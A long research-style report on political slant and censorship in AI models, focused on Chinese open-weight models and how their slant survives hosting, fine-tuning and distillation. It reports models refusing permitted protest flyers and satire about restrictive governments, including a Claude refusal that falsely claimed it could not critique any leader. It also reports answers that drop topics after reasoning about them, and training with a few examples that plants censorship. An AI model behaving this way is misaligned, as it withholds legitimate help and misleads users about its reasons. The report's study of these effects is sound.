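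The measured rate of slant also depends on how researchers count refusals. Suppose they ask a model 100 questions, and it refuses 36, gives state-aligned answers to 10 and answers 54 fairly. The rate is 46 percent if refusals count as slant, 10 percent if they count as neutral, and about 16 percent (10 of 64) if researchers leave them out. Ozerov's chart lets readers switch between these three methods. NewsGuard's figure combines refusals with errors, so a chatbot that declined to discuss the news would score as badly as one that spread falsehoods. The figure also measures reliability in general, so it is a poor guide to how often DeepSeek repeats Beijing's position.

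The language of a question usually matters, but one audit found almost no effect. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced nearly the same refusals and official answers as questions in Mandarin. Language may have little effect on the most sensitive questions because a model that usually gives the official answer in English can't give it much more often in Chinese. On CEIAS's Taiwan question, for example, 71 percent of the answers in English already gave the official position.

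The audits also accessed the models in different ways. NewsGuard used DeepSeek's chatbot, Pan and Xu used developer interfaces, and CEIAS used OpenRouter. When Colville and colleagues asked the same version of R1 about Uyghur cultural exchanges, it gave a stock official reply on some hosts and a detailed one on others. On Moonshot's own website, Kimi K2 Thinking began answering some questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. The downloaded weights give more official answers without that interruption, so testing only the weights or only the website would miss part of the model's behavior.

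The form of answer requested can also affect the results. When Ozerov made models reply only yes or no, some results changed substantially, and more of the models reasoned about which answer they were expected to give on the test. Yang and colleagues found slightly more state-aligned framing when they asked for an open-ended account of a picture than when they asked for a plain description.

AI models now do most of the scoring, and their scores don't always agree. When Claude scored the replies in the picture study, the Chinese models produced state-aligned framing 3.2 times as often as the other two. When GPT-5.5 scored the same replies by the same rules, the ratio was 1.6. Three human experts labelled a sample of 200 replies, and a majority of them gave a ratio of 1.6.

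Compared with the human labels, both AI judges seem to have missed many state-aligned replies. For every 100 replies that most of the experts considered state-aligned, Claude would have caught about 44 and wrongly flagged about seven others. The true rates are therefore probably higher than the published ones, though Claude may have overestimated the gap between Chinese and other models. The experts almost always agreed on what counted as a refusal but often disagreed about state-aligned framing. Refusals are therefore easier to count reliably, but recent Chinese models produce fewer of them.

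## Do models from other countries favour their own governments' positions?

American models side with the US government on some disputes with China and with the Chinese government on others, and most readily criticise American leaders. Chinese models favour their own government much more consistently. But American models also move closer to the Chinese government's positions when asked in Mandarin, and several often refuse to help users criticise governments that punish their critics.

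### American and Chinese models on the same disputes

A model that agrees with a pro-American statement may favour America, or it may agree with almost any statement. To tell which, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each model every statement and its reverse in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. One statement was that a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its reverse was that the commitment would do more to undermine stability.

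The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored answers from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). A model that agrees with both a pro-US statement and its reverse scores +1 and −1, which average to zero. A model that agrees with the statement but disagrees with its reverse scores +1 both times.

The current version of the study covers five Chinese models, five American ones and France's Mistral Small. The researchers asked about seven disputes in English and Mandarin, repeating each question 64 times, and collected 19,712 answers. All five Chinese models took China's side overall, with scores from −0.35 for GLM 5.1 to −1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The American models ranged from −0.28 to +0.52, and Mistral was close to zero.

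| Dispute | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 |
| Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme | +0.23 | −0.72 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 |
| The dollar's dominance | −1.02 | −1.16 |

The American models' answers favoured China's position on trade and on the dollar. The test covered each dispute with only one statement and its reverse, so a score may reflect the merits of that statement as much as bias towards a country. For example, a model's answers could oppose American tariffs because many economists do.

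All 11 models moved towards China's side in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84, almost as much as the 0.87 gap between the average Chinese and American models. In Portuguese the average shift was only 0.12, so most of the effect comes from Mandarin itself rather than from switching away from English. This fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that state media shape what models learn from Chinese text.

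The effects of language and country are roughly additive, so the average American model would score about −0.3 in Mandarin, close to the average Chinese model's score in English. A Mandarin speaker who switches from DeepSeek to an American chatbot would still get slanted answers, though the slant would usually be milder. Ozerov's scores for Vals AI overlapped in a similar way.

Most companies in the study supplied only one model, so the comparison can't separate a country's influence from a company's own choices. Also, few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "disagree", and its answers to ordinary questions might be more balanced.

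### Leaders and public figures

The American and French models in one study did not favour their own presidents, although models loyal to their home countries probably would. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models in March 2025 to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). Both American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok, gave President Trump negative ratings. France's Mistral rated Emmanuel Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok gave Volodymyr Zelenskyy a very high rating, although xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was criticising him at the time.

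DeepSeek was a partial exception, rating Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in Simplified Chinese. In its reasoning before one answer, it mentioned "avoiding commentary on domestic policies", then declared resolute support for Xi's leadership in the answer itself. But it also rated Macron above Xi, Taiwan and Japan above China, and Xi slightly below neutral on human rights.

Chang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek a starting opinion of each leader. The more favourable that opinion, the more the models agreed with a flattering falsehood, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. DeepSeek rejected a false story about a coup against Xi whatever its starting opinion. The test used only one flattering and one hostile claim per leader, so the wording of the coup story could explain that result.

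Ratings of public figures are a crude measure of whether a model favours a government's positions, since a model can rate a president poorly and still repeat his government's account of a war. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 public figures in up to six languages, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" instead of asking for opinions directly. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person.

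Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models gave more favourable answers about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave more favourable answers about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes the language and the model's country together, but the study also examined each separately and found that both mattered.

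Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable towards people associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favourable towards those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Both companies are based in the United States, so the government's official positions can't explain the difference.

### Help with criticising a government

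A model can also protect a government by refusing to help its critics. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post.

The requests targeted leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities. Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States have no laws against it or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the freer ones, but the rates differed greatly between models, as these eight show.

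| Model | Refusals, freer countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump on all five attempts but never wrote one against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it wrote that it couldn't critique Xi "or any other political leader", which was untrue given that it had written the Trump flyers. Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the King of Thailand and cited the country's lèse-majesté laws, which ban insults to the monarchy.

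Models may be applying one country's restrictions on speech to people in other countries, without making this clear to them and perhaps without anyone having intended it. The Oversight Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy". It gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer for a protest about events in China. Australian law allows the flyer, but a model may refuse to write it.

The experiment didn't quite test that example, because the flyer request began "There is a protest in" and the country's name, so a model could reasonably assume the user was in China and might be arrested. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which involved no protest. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12 percent for the freer countries. Some refusals may therefore come from concern for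 the user's safety, although the Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable.

The Board says it can't determine the cause. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, adds that the test doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. "Censorship-by-proxy" therefore describes the effect on the user better than it explains the refusal. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test covered only ten countries. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive countries, but anything from about 3 to 27 times would fit the data.

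Llama 4 Maverick is an American open-weight model, so people who download it may get these refusals too. The refusals probably come from the weights, because the researchers had switched off the hosting companies' optional filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly.

The researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether each government was doing a good job, deserved support or deserved protests. DeepSeek-V3 sided with the Chinese authorities in all 60 answers about them. Grok 4 Fast sided with the American authorities in only 3 percent of 31 answers, but it was slightly more negative about the authorities in China, Chile and Turkey. The low figure may reflect a general reluctance to endorse politicians, though Grok was much more favourable to Taiwan's.

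### Russian and Gulf models

Russia has its own models, including YandexGPT and GigaChat, which comes from the state-controlled bank Sberbank. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared these two with 12 other models by asking them to describe 2,371 political figures in six languages. Both Russian models refused most often when the request was in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia.

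Many of these refusals used stock text. When the researchers asked YandexGPT in Russian about Hunter Biden, it returned a message that many websites had information on the topic, with a link to a search page. Identical replies to different questions suggest a filter outside the model's weights.

Gemini showed a similar pattern with its default safety filters on, refusing most often when asked about figures from the United States and other developed countries. No American law forbids companies from describing American politicians, so Google was probably trying to avoid political controversy. A high refusal rate for domestic figures is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of state control.

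Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, described 109 disputed historical events, such as the Korean War, to four models and asked them to choose between two countries' accounts. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American account over the Soviet one 64 percent of the time and over the Chinese one 71 percent of the time. When the researchers labelled the American and Chinese accounts by country, GigaChat-Max chose the American one only 14 percent of the time and usually called the two equally correct.

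This is some evidence that a Russian model doesn't automatically take Moscow's side, but we can infer little from it about current politics. The researchers' published prompt is in English, while GigaChat's refusals in the other study were mostly in Russian. A model might also accept an American account of 1950 but repeat the Kremlin's account of Ukraine. One of the researchers' listed affiliations is Sber AI, part of the group that makes GigaChat, so a test by outsiders would be useful.

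The evidence on Gulf models is even thinner. Buyl and colleagues included Jais, from the Emirati company G42, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia. Both differed from all the other models and were less favourable towards people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. But both are fairly small models from 2024, and a difference in general values doesn't show whether they repeat their governments' accounts of particular events. A better test would be to ask them about Saudi or Emirati policy in Arabic and English, then ask the same questions about other countries' policies.

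### The American order on "woke AI"

Democratic governments can also pressure developers. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. First, the models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Second, they must be ideologically neutral, which means developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

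The order focuses on diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as suppressing or distorting facts, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. Although the order demands neutrality, that focus gives companies more reason to remove a left-wing slant than a right-wing one.

The White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into contract terms in December 2025. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires companies to give agencies documentation about the model and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and details of any changes a developer made to comply with another government's rules. A company that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

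Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In May 2026 the Energy Department issued its own document implementing the memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

So far these are mostly paperwork requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance only requires sellers to provide information and doesn't ban any particular model. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the guidance for letting companies evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

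China's content rules go much further than the order because they cover chatbots for the general public, while an American company can avoid the order by not selling to the government. But a company that trains one model for all its customers might change that model to keep a federal contract, and the change would also reach users abroad.

Agencies don't have to apply the memo's terms to models they acquire under a free open-source licence, although OMB tells them to check such models before use. An agency that downloaded a Chinese model for free could therefore avoid the contract terms, including the option to ask about changes made for Beijing. None of the audits above compares a company's models before and after the order, so they can't show whether the order has changed any answers.

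### What counts as neutral

The American order assumes that a model can be neutral. Buyl and colleagues doubt this because they think every culture and ideology defines neutrality in its own way. They warn that governments could abuse rules requiring neutrality, and would prefer rules that make companies disclose their design choices and that stop a few models from dominating. If every model reflects its makers' values, Chinese models are not unusual in doing so.

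One reply is that a legal duty to suppress facts differs in kind from a cultural slant. An American company may have blind spots, but its staff can argue about them and a competitor can release a model without them. A Chinese company that serves the public at home and its domestic competitors all have to follow the government's content rules.

A slant that comes from a company's own values should vary between companies, while a legal duty should push all the companies it covers in the same direction, especially on the subjects the government cares about most. For the Chinese models, the results from Guey and colleagues seem to fit a legal duty better, because all five leaned towards China and the gap with American models was largest on Taiwan and Xinjiang. But the law can't explain why American models also moved towards China in Mandarin.

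Google's models show how much choice an American company has over what its models refuse. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of the requests to criticise authorities in restrictive countries, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A Chinese company would find it very hard to offer the Chinese public a chatbot that wrote flyers against Xi. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 was less helpful than either DeepSeek model to a user who wanted such material about a restrictive country. Restrictions required by law are harder to remove, but companies can impose equally severe ones themselves.

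Many audits also judge slant from a liberal-democratic standpoint. Ozerov's definition of a pro-China answer refers to Western liberal-democratic standards, and the Oversight Board relies on international human rights law and Freedom House ratings. Rozado (2025) notes in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that political questionnaires are also biased in where they place the centre.

Moving the neutral point changes how models are labelled but not the differences between them. If neutral were −0.5 on the scale from −2 to +2, GLM 5.1, at −0.35, would count as slightly pro-American, and the American average would be 0.62 points from neutral instead of 0.12. The gap between the average Chinese and American models would still be 0.87, and every model would still move towards China in Mandarin.

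The choice of standpoint matters more when researchers look for missing information, because they have to decide what a complete answer should contain. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. Most of those models were Western, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models. For political figures born in China, the models reached the 80 percent threshold on any crime, or any effort to fight one, in only nine of 57 cases.

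The objection is weaker when the answer leaves out a fact central to the question. People who disagree about whether the Communist Party governs well could still agree that DeepSeek didn't answer when Colville and colleagues asked it for the death toll in the Sichuan schools.

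## Does the slant survive when others download, adapt and host the model?

The slant often survives a download because developers train much of it into the weights. Several companies have retrained Chinese models to remove most of it, but few businesses that adopt a model have a reason to do the same. Ordinary adaptation, such as extra training in a local language, has left some models with almost none of the slant and others with a good deal of it.

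### The same model on different machines

DeepSeek's R1 censors its answers even when people run it on their own computers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model about subjects that China's censors had removed from the internet. They dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept the 10,030 that R1 still censored. In 97 percent of these cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock reply that was positive about China, and in the rest it refused to answer.

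The researchers chose those 10,030 questions because R1 censored its answers to them, so they can't be used to measure how often it censors. A second set, with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, gives a better measure. R1 censored its answers to all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. On the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, it censored 20 of the 30.

Other Chinese models handled the 10,030 questions very differently. DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers reached through Microsoft's servers, censored 13 percent of them. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 questions when it ran locally, most of them about Tiananmen Square, but the version on Alibaba's own website was much stricter. Most of QwQ's refusals therefore came from Alibaba's service, whereas R1's censorship was in its weights. The researchers counted only clear refusals, so the local copy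 of QwQ may still have given the official line in some answers.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models had more of the censorship in their weights. The research project SpeechMap tested them in May 2025 and found that the downloadable versions broadly censored criticism of China, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. SpeechMap also got many error messages from Qwen-Max, which Alibaba offers only through its own service, and took them as a sign that the service has an additional filter.

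Hosting a model on another company's servers doesn't remove any slant in its weights. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models through OpenRouter. The open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B passed three questions in Chinese and two in English, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B passed nine in each language. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so an answer that only set out both sides' claims could fail. Even so, Qwen's answers would have had to be very different to score close to Llama's.

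A host can still shift the slant in either direction by adding a system prompt, without retraining the model. Chinese models generally became less favourable to China when Ozerov used a system prompt that placed them inside an American company.

### What R1 wrote before it answered

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers to find what the answers left out. The study used DeepSeek's own paid interface to ask R1 to comment, in Chinese, on 646 topics from the same archive of censored articles that Naseh and colleagues had used.

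R1 gave no answer on twelve topics (1.9 percent). It returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four and a blank response for the other eight. On another 72 topics (11 percent), its reasoning mentioned the topic, but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. This happened most often with the legal system, politics and history, and never with technology or the environment. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

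The error messages must come from the service, because weights only produce text. The source of the 72 evasive answers is less clear. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to change the subject after reasoning about it, or the company's servers may alter the text between the reasoning and the answer. Testing the downloaded weights on the same topics would help distinguish these explanations, but Qiu and colleagues tested only DeepSeek's interface.

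The keyword count is also a crude measure. A stock reply that calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China contains the word "Taiwan", so it would pass. Qiu and colleagues tried to catch subtler changes by having DeepSeek-V3 write its own answer from R1's reasoning. V3's answers often contained words such as "objective" and "transparency" that were missing from R1's, while R1 more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the party newspaper *People's Daily*. But "dimension" and "core" were also among the words most often missing from R1's answers, so some of the difference is probably stylistic.

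Naseh and colleagues found that R1 usually skipped its reasoning when it censored an answer, but Qiu and colleagues got reasoning on all but 12 topics. The results may differ partly because Naseh and colleagues asked direct questions, while Qiu and colleagues invited R1 to comment on a social issue.

### Retraining models to remove the censorship

In 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and published the result as R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues asked it their 10,030 questions through Perplexity's interface and got no refusals or stock replies.

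But R1 1776's answers were not always accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 of the questions with those the original R1 gave after the researchers bypassed its censorship. One AI judge rated the original more accurate in 62.5 percent of cases, and another in 58 percent. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. One judge marked this as false and preferred the original's account, which traced his activism to the late 1970s.

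This comparison favors R1, because an ordinary user would have got a stock reply instead of its better answers. The researchers were also comparing Perplexity's model with their own method, and they relied on AI models for the judging. The comparison still suggests that R1 contained more information about these subjects than its normal answers revealed, and that retraining got it to discuss them without making it reliable.

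Three companies published similar figures for Qwen models in October and November 2026. Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, Hirundo trained Qwen3-Coder further to make it forget certain behaviour, and Nous Research retrained Qwen3.8-27B to make Arete-27B. The figures for Interpretic and Hirundo come from *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, and those for Arete come from *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026).

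| Company | Questions | What counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set, in Chinese | Censored answers | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo | 500 questions of its own | Censorship, bias or propaganda | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Nous Research | 803 questions of its own | Adopting the Chinese state's account | 22% | 0.9% |

Interpretic measured 87 percent and Nous 22 percent for the same starting model. Interpretic asked only sensitive questions, while Nous covered subjects as broad as education and the environment and left refusals out of its measure of propaganda. The fall within each row is therefore more meaningful than any comparison between rows.

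All three companies measured their own products. Hirundo also evaluates and repairs open-weight models for other organisations, so it benefits commercially from reporting a large problem that it can fix. Interpretic didn't name the AI model that graded the answers, and it published no paper or code. At the start of November, nobody outside Hirundo and Interpretic appeared to have repeated either company's test. Nous has published its questions, grading instructions and training data, which makes its figures easier to check. But it also has an interest in the result, since it argues that open-weight models reduce risk as long as there are "companies like Nous that can operate on the weights".

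A model can repeat fewer official narratives and still leave out relevant facts. Nous took two to four facts from a source article for each question and scored answers from 0 to 5 on how many of those facts they included. The average rose from 2.32 to 2.98. Part of this rise follows automatically from the drop in official narratives, because any answer that replaced even one fact with the state's account scored zero. Google's Gemma 4 31B adopted the state's account in only 0.5 percent of its answers, but its average fact score was 2.58.

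The modifications seem to have done little damage to other abilities, at least on the few measures available. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 reasoned as well as the original. Hirundo's modified model wrote working apps about as often as the unmodified one on ten programming tasks, which did not include the task Hirundo had used to study security flaws.

Removing a Chinese slant doesn't make a model neutral. Nous says it trained Arete "to reinforce Western values", and it used an American model, Inkling, as the teacher. A user in Jakarta who switches from Qwen to Arete gets a model that an American company deliberately shaped, though the company has announced its aim and published the data.

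Outside tests suggest that some of the original slant can remain. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less towards China and endorsed fewer official positions, but that the original lean "can still creep out". Colville and colleagues similarly found that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek no longer refused to answer but still gave guided answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor a permanent part of the model. Refusals follow a few fixed patterns, so they may be easier to train away than a preference for certain facts and phrases.

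### Who makes these changes?

Retraining takes money and a motive. Naseh and colleagues think an academic budget can't cover retraining a model the size of R1, which has nearly 700 billion weights. Nous and Interpretic chose an Alibaba model about one twenty-fifth as large. Once a company publishes retrained weights, everyone else can use them, but each user has to know about the slant and prefer the modified version to Alibaba's original.

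Some developers check a model for censorship before building on it. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* describes how a developer looking for a model to fine-tune tested a local copy of Qwen2 and concluded that the censorship was bad enough to be a problem. In June 2024, Willison (2024) reported on a test of Dolphin, a family of fine-tuned models, in which some versions built on Qwen2 already seemed to have lost the censorship.

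A company that adapts a model for customer service has much less reason to check for slant. Suppose a Brazilian bank fine-tunes Qwen on 50,000 conversations about cards and loans, none of which mentions Taiwan. This wouldn't train the model to answer questions about Taiwan differently, although it might change those answers by accident. No published test seems to compare a model's political answers before and after an ordinary commercial adaptation like this.

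The bank's customers may never see the slant, because it depends on the task. R1 showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to translate or summarise 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. In Ozerov's audit, using a model as a coding agent also weakened the slant. But some of the routine work still contained official terms for Taiwan, which a count of refusals and stock replies would miss.

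### What a new model inherits

Distillation passes on little of the slant. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models. Naseh and colleagues put the same 10,030 questions to all six, and the models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of the questions, mostly ones about Tiananmen Square. These rates are tiny, though Ko cites the study as evidence that R1's censorship transfers to the models distilled from it.

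The training examples probably explain why. If nearly all of them were about mathematics, code and other harmless subjects, the smaller models had little chance to learn R1's political answers. Naseh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary training examples plus some censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 added answers, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more of its answers on other sensitive subjects, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed.

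Including just ten stock replies in the training data produced a censorship rate of 82 percent, and ten identical refusals produced 98.5 percent. A developer who trains a model on a Chinese model's answers could therefore pass on the slant with a handful of political examples, or avoid most of it by leaving them out. The experiment doesn't show whether ten examples would still matter among 800,000, because the researchers didn't vary the size of the main set.

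Extra training in a local language is a more common adaptation, since Qwen alone was the base for 39 percent of new fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to Colville and colleagues. The best evidence comes from Japan, where Ito and Takaguchi found 19 open models that six companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four of these, all built on Qwen, with 300 questions from a Chinese test set that checks compliance with the content rules. They counted refusals and "reservations", meaning replies with phrases such as "as an AI language model".

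| Models | Refusals and reservations |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese model D | 35.7% |
| Japanese model C | 11% |
| Japanese models A and B | 0% |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8% |

Model D scored within the range of the Qwen models tested, about 30 to 67 percent. Model C's rate is weaker evidence, because one of the American Llama models scored 21 percent. Many of the questions are requests for help with things like spreading false information, which a cautious model from any country might refuse. The content of C's answers is better evidence. In one, it called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China" and cited the Chinese constitution.

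All four models had further training on Japanese text, so that training alone doesn't explain why two lost the refusals and two kept some. Ito and Takaguchi could not tell which step made the difference, and they kept the models' names secret, so outsiders can't investigate. They also asked the questions in Chinese, whereas a Japanese customer would write in Japanese and might get quite different answers.

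The slant is often weaker in other languages, but not always. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. SpeechMap found that Qwen3's censorship was less consistent in Finnish than in English. But Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports that in one test by the China Media Project, Qwen answered a question about China's image more openly in Danish and Chinese than in English. A company can't assume that the slant will be weaker in its own language without testing the model.

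### National and regional models

Some governments now support models built on Chinese ones. Ito and Takaguchi note that several of the Japanese models had been registered as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency. They advise caution with that label, since a Japanese-language model from a Japanese developer can still give the Chinese government's official answers.

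Singapore's national AI programme switched its SEA-LION model from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), Alibaba trained the underlying model on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the new version was trained on another 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages. That is about one new token for every 360 old ones. We can't tell from this ratio how much the model changed, since Waight and colleagues shifted a model's answers with only 6,400 articles.

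AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026) describes a later version, built on one Qwen model and also distilled from a much larger one to make it fluent in the region's languages and cultures. Its languages include Vietnamese and Filipino, and both Vietnam and the Philippines dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. If the training questions touched on that dispute, the larger model's answers could have passed Beijing's position to the new model, and the Taiwan experiment suggests that it would not take many such answers.

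In *Political Features of Qwen-Derived Large Language Models*, Ito and Takaguchi compared Southeast Asian models built on Qwen with the original, again using sensitive questions in Chinese. They looked for evasive answers as well as explicit refusals. The original Qwen was closest to official Chinese narratives, and several of the derivative models were less close, with large differences between them. The published summary doesn't name the models or give their scores, so it doesn't show how SEA-LION answers.

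There seems to be no public test for slant in Japan's largest model, Rakuten AI 3.0. Rakuten released it in March 2026 as part of a government-backed programme to develop Japanese AI (Rakuten, 2026). The company did not disclose the underlying model, but users found references to DeepSeek-V3 in its files, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. DeepSeek-V3 censored far fewer questions than R1 in the test by Naseh and colleagues, and Rakuten's own training may have changed the answers further. A Japanese company choosing the model for its staff would have to test it for slant itself.

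## Why are Chinese open-weight models spreading, and how many people do they reach?

Companies adopt Chinese open-weight models mainly because they are cheap, nearly as capable as the best American models and easy to adapt. The Chinese government encourages their spread, but the developers also have commercial reasons for it. The models have been downloaded billions of times, though probably far fewer people encounter political content through them.

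### Cheap, capable and free to change

By 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was competing with the best American models, although observers had expected censorship to hold Chinese AI back when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* cites Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, who thought censorship made Chinese models unlikely to approach ChatGPT's level.

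By late 2026, the leading open models matched the scores of top closed models within two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn report. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a test of web page design. It costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

That price difference matters most for routine work in bulk. If a company wanted 200-token summaries of 250,000 customer calls a day, it would need 50 million tokens of output. That would cost $220 a day from GLM-5.2 and $2,500 from Fable 5, before any charge for processing the calls. Businesses in poorer countries may be able to afford AI only at the lower price.

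A company that downloads the weights can also train the model on its own data, run it on its own servers and keep using it even if the developer changes its terms. Its customers' messages don't have to pass through China. Amazon, which hosts a version of R1, told ChinaFile that it doesn't share users' questions or the model's answers with model developers.

American developers offer few large models to download. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest open model from a Chinese laboratory had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion. Most American open releases above 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models.

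Ranking models by quality instead of size gives a similar picture. Two committees of the US House of Representatives consulted a quality ranking for a November 2026 report, and that ranking placed the best American open model tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Many users know about the censorship and choose the models anyway. ChinaFile quotes a Reddit user who wrote that China's "internal matters are not mine".

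### Is the spread state policy?

*Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, cites a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so that foreign users come to depend on Chinese technology. According to the committees, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help the leading developers sustain heavy losses.

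*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sees a strategy of using state money to kill competition.

All this is good evidence that the Chinese government wants foreigners to use Chinese AI. But the quoted phrases are about markets and dependence, not opinions about Taiwan. Colville and colleagues did find officials and scholars who want to use generative AI for propaganda abroad, but that doesn't show that this political ambition led any company to publish its weights.

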